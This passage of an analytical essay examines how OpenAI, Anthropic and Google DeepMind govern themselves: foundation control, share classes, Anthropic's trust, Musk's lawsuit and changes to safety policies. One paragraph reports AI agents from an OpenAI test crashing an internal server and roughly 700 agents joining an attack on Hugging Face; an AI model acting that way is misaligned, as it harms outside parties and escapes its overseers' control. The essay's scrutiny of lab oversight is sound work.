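These conditions are much stronger than a safety framework, because OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The attorneys general also matter because, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

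The attorneys general have less power over future changes than they had over the conversion. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, but the agreement doesn't include a power to veto the change, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court quickly. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may be less interested in OpenAI.

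### The foundation's first year in control

The best evidence that the foundation uses its powers comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

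The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but its members work part-time and, as far as is publicly known, have no staff of their own for overseeing the company.

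It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security", since OpenAI has not published a definition. This matters because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they can weigh shareholders' interests on everything except safety, while at the foundation they have to put the mission first. The California agreement required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and in September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

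OpenAI's safety framework has also had a mixed year. In August the company accepted a real setback by pausing some training and testing because a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. But OpenAI had promised to update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model reached that level, and it had not written the update.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, narrower than its existing one, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and mostly covers models released to outsiders. California can fine OpenAI for violating the narrower framework. OpenAI still has the broader one, but a law that makes labs follow their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

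### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI, tried to undo the change in court. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He sought up to $134 billion. He also asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

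On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

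A time limit on lawsuits is a particular problem when a commitment erodes gradually. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, accepted far more money in 2023 and converted in 2025. A donor who waits to see whether the charity will keep its promise may lose the right to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, and the 2025 agreement should make a future breach easier to identify. For now, the state attorneys general are much more likely than donors to hold OpenAI to its mission. The lawsuit still helped the attorneys general indirectly, because Kolter testified in it about the committee's delays.

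### Did OpenAI need the money?

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued its mission as an ordinary charity. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. A lab that falls behind has little influence over how others build AGI. The restructuring also left the foundation with a stake and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), though the foundation gave away only about $41 million that year.

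Critics reply that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and that the charter sets out when OpenAI should stop competing. They also doubt that the foundation will use its control. The campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its power was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony about two delays weakened that claim, but they are a modest record for a body that can replace the whole board.

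OpenAI is probably right that a charity funded by donations could not have built frontier models. But the capped-profit company had already raised billions with the caps in place, so the need for money does not show that the caps had to be removed. Later investors insisted on a conversion, and by then OpenAI had staff, customers and contracts that depended on their money. The attorneys general faced a choice much like the government's in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. A policy of blocking any conversion might have been the better one to announce in 2019, but by 2025 enforcing it would have put a very large company at risk.

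Regulators may soon face a similar choice. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who belong to a coalition of critics, want regulators to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks of its structure. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) also reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

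The foundation could sell all its ordinary shares after a listing and still appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from its Class N shares. It could also give up the Class N shares, and the California agreement leaves that decision to the foundation's own board.

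## Anthropic's trust, safety policy and share listing

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, reached the stock market before OpenAI did. It has made two long-term commitments: an ownership structure designed to keep investors from taking control, and a safety policy for how the company will handle dangerous models. The listing left the ownership structure largely intact. Anthropic has rewritten the safety policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the policy's central promise, which was to pause.

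### The listing

Anthropic filed its S-1, the document US companies publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Several suppliers also bought shares in a private sale, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

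The company therefore has public shareholders for the first time, but it has given them very little power.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates the right to a share of the profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
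| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share carries the deciding vote on shareholder resolutions and on the election of every director the trust does not choose, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a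 say over the controlling vote.

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted in August, when the company was preparing the change.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their share. If they deadlock, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' share also goes in favour, and the proposal passes. Public shareholders can therefore win a vote only when the founders deadlock.

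### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company created the trust's special class of stock in 2023, and the trust gained the right to elect directors in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). It can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and founders and investors cannot dismiss those four by an ordinary vote.

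Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed in October. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the trust as a body for good governance in general.

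The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is appointing directors. It made its fourth board appointment in April 2026, and one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust still had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so for at least four months the trust's appointees could not outvote the company's management.

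Even with all four seats filled, the trust cannot stop a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit rule sending decisions about dangerous models to the board. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a committee with written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's trust can choose directors but cannot make their decisions, so its power works slowly and depends on choosing the right people.

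### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long suspected that shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the trust in 2023 called this a failsafe against trustees who go wrong. According to Longterm Wiki, there were two routes to making such a change, and one of them at one point required 85% of the voting power.

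Anthropic kept most of these terms private for three years. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust could block major decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. An undisclosed rule can still bind a company, but outsiders cannot protest when someone changes it.

After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders apparently cannot do it alone, which is a real protection. For example, if the trust's four directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for releasing a dangerous model, the founders would need the staff's support to overrule them. The founders control the general vote, but that vote does not decide who holds those four seats.

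The staff might well side with Amodei, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own stock whose value depends on the company's growth. They may care more about safety than most workers do, and many joined for that reason. But Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not have when they defeated the company's directors.

### When the founders leave

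The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can direct it, so if only three were left, two people could control 50.1% of the general vote. The seven include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

After the share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would then need up to three years to replace the directors elected by shareholders, and would still face four appointed by the trust. The trust's own share does not expire, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

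Olson thought the problem of succession undermined autocrats' promises. This arrangement handles that problem better than most in politics, because Anthropic has named the body that takes over and given it votes in advance. But the trust has so far worked only alongside founders who broadly agree with it. Nobody knows how the trustees would behave in a dispute with the founders, or how well they would run the company alone.

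### What investors and suppliers can still do

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. The directors' duty to consider it is most useful as a defense for decisions that don't maximize shareholders' profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him a poor owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could.

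The duty is less useful against careless directors, though the listing has made it slightly easier to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue over that duty if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation, $2 million is about a millionth of the company, so a campaign group with one wealthy donor could qualify. The group would still have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest that drove their decision, or made a choice no reasonable person would make.

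Suppliers can also influence Anthropic without holding votes. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can only meet them by growing very fast. Whoever sat on the board, a long pause would leave the company paying for computing power while its income stalled.

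### Danish companies owned by foundations

Foundations, which have no ordinary owners, have controlled companies in Denmark for more than a century. They control about a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder gave the foundation enough shares to control the company permanently, along with a charter requiring it to look after the business and spend any surplus on science or charity.

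In their 2018 paper *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, carried less debt and survived longer. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen exchange performed no worse than companies with ordinary owners, which is surprising because nobody at a foundation gets rich by pushing managers to do better.

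The comparison has a serious selection problem. People do not usually set up a foundation to own a failing company, so these firms were probably stronger than average from the start. Matching them with others of the same size and industry removes only part of the difference, because it does not account for the founder's confidence in the business. The survival figures also partly reflect restrictions in the charters. Many healthy companies disappear from the records because a rival buys them, but a company whose foundation is barred from selling it will not disappear that way, even if it is badly run.

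Danish foundations also differ from Anthropic's trust in ways that should make them stronger. They own valuable shares and fund themselves from the dividends, a public authority supervises them, and founders cannot easily take the company back. Anthropic's trust has no economic stake and no comparable supervisor.

In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting power to change Novo Nordisk's board. The company's chairman and six other directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which holds about 77% of the votes with 28% of the shares. The foundation wanted a faster overhaul of the board because the company was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the company. The Danish record is good evidence that this kind of control lasts, but because foundations have mostly used it to protect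 the business, the record offers almost no evidence about an owner who must sometimes hold the business back.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic's second commitment concerns what it does with that freedom from investors. In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky gave a general name to the approach that Anthropic and other labs were taking. An if-then commitment states that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, then the lab will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay development or release until it does. (Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and later joined Anthropic.)

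Suppose a lab worries that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It first chooses tests that would reveal this ability, then decides which protections would be adequate, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model. It runs the tests regularly while training new models. If a model shows the ability before the protections are ready, the lab waits until they are.

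People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule that takes effect only when a model crosses a capability threshold. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects to give up nothing by making the promise, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard. But a lab can also sign before it knows how much it will have to give up. The full burden comes when a model crosses the threshold, just when the lab has a valuable product to sell. A lab under time pressure also has a reason to read an ambiguous test result as a pass, and it usually designs and grades the tests itself.

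### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first major safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The company borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities got ahead of the safeguards for their level. It allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

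The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the exception, which previously only a rogue state could trigger. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

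The policy still affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing it, Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards, including new filters and tighter controls on copying the model. However, eight days before the release it had narrowed the security standard for that level, so the safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that the company had loosened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

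In the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards moved to the second category. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals on which it would grade itself.

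Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped its policy would encourage binding laws, but few had been passed. It also thought no company could reach the highest security levels without help from governments.

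Some of these reasons reflect things Anthropic learned after 2023. The best example is the ambiguity of the tests. A rule that looks more precise than it is can do harm by rewarding whoever reads the results most hopefully. But the argument about competitors was available from the start, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and a promise to pause only matters when pausing would let somebody else get ahead. This looks like a fairly pure case of time inconsistency, although the managers who gave up the promise sincerely believed that keeping it would have been worse for everyone.

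Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that, without fixed triggers, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

The trust did not prevent any of these revisions. The policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the trustees. This makes a careless rewrite less likely but gives nobody outside the company a veto. A company can keep the same ownership structure for decades and still change the promises it was built to protect every year or so.

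### A threshold crossed in November

The new approach depends on candid risk reports, but METR soon said that Anthropic's August report had understated how much its models' progress was accelerating. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

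Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, which few companies would do for a critic. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in another amendment to its S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

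The 2024 version of the policy set the threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured in effective computing power, which counts both added hardware and better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or more than a thousandfold. Under a 2025 version, crossing it would have required Anthropic to meet a higher security standard, or to pause if it could not.

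On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down by itself, although Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying it would not. Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own research.

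The release pause is closest to an if-then commitment, because it delays a product until a safeguard is ready. The episode is also the best evidence so far that the ownership structure works as intended. A company with ordinary shareholders would have found it awkward to sell them $81 billion of stock and delay its next product within a fortnight. Because Anthropic's founders did not need anyone's permission to delay the release, they can also end the delay whenever they like.

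The benefit of the six-week training delay may be very small. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts. The estimate leaves out the benefit of any security improvements the company makes in the meantime, and rivals might find it easier to slow down once one lab has done so. But the next delay would have to be much longer, or stop much more of the research, to noticeably change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

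### How Google DeepMind can change its policy

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, similarly lists "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and describes the protections a model should have when it reaches them. The company revised the framework in February and September 2025. In the February version, it warned that Google's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made the same argument a year later for dropping its promise.

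No trust or foundation has any say over Google's framework. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Google's management can therefore rewrite the framework, subject to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. California's SB 53 requires both Google and Anthropic to disclose such changes, but neither company needs the state's approval to make them.
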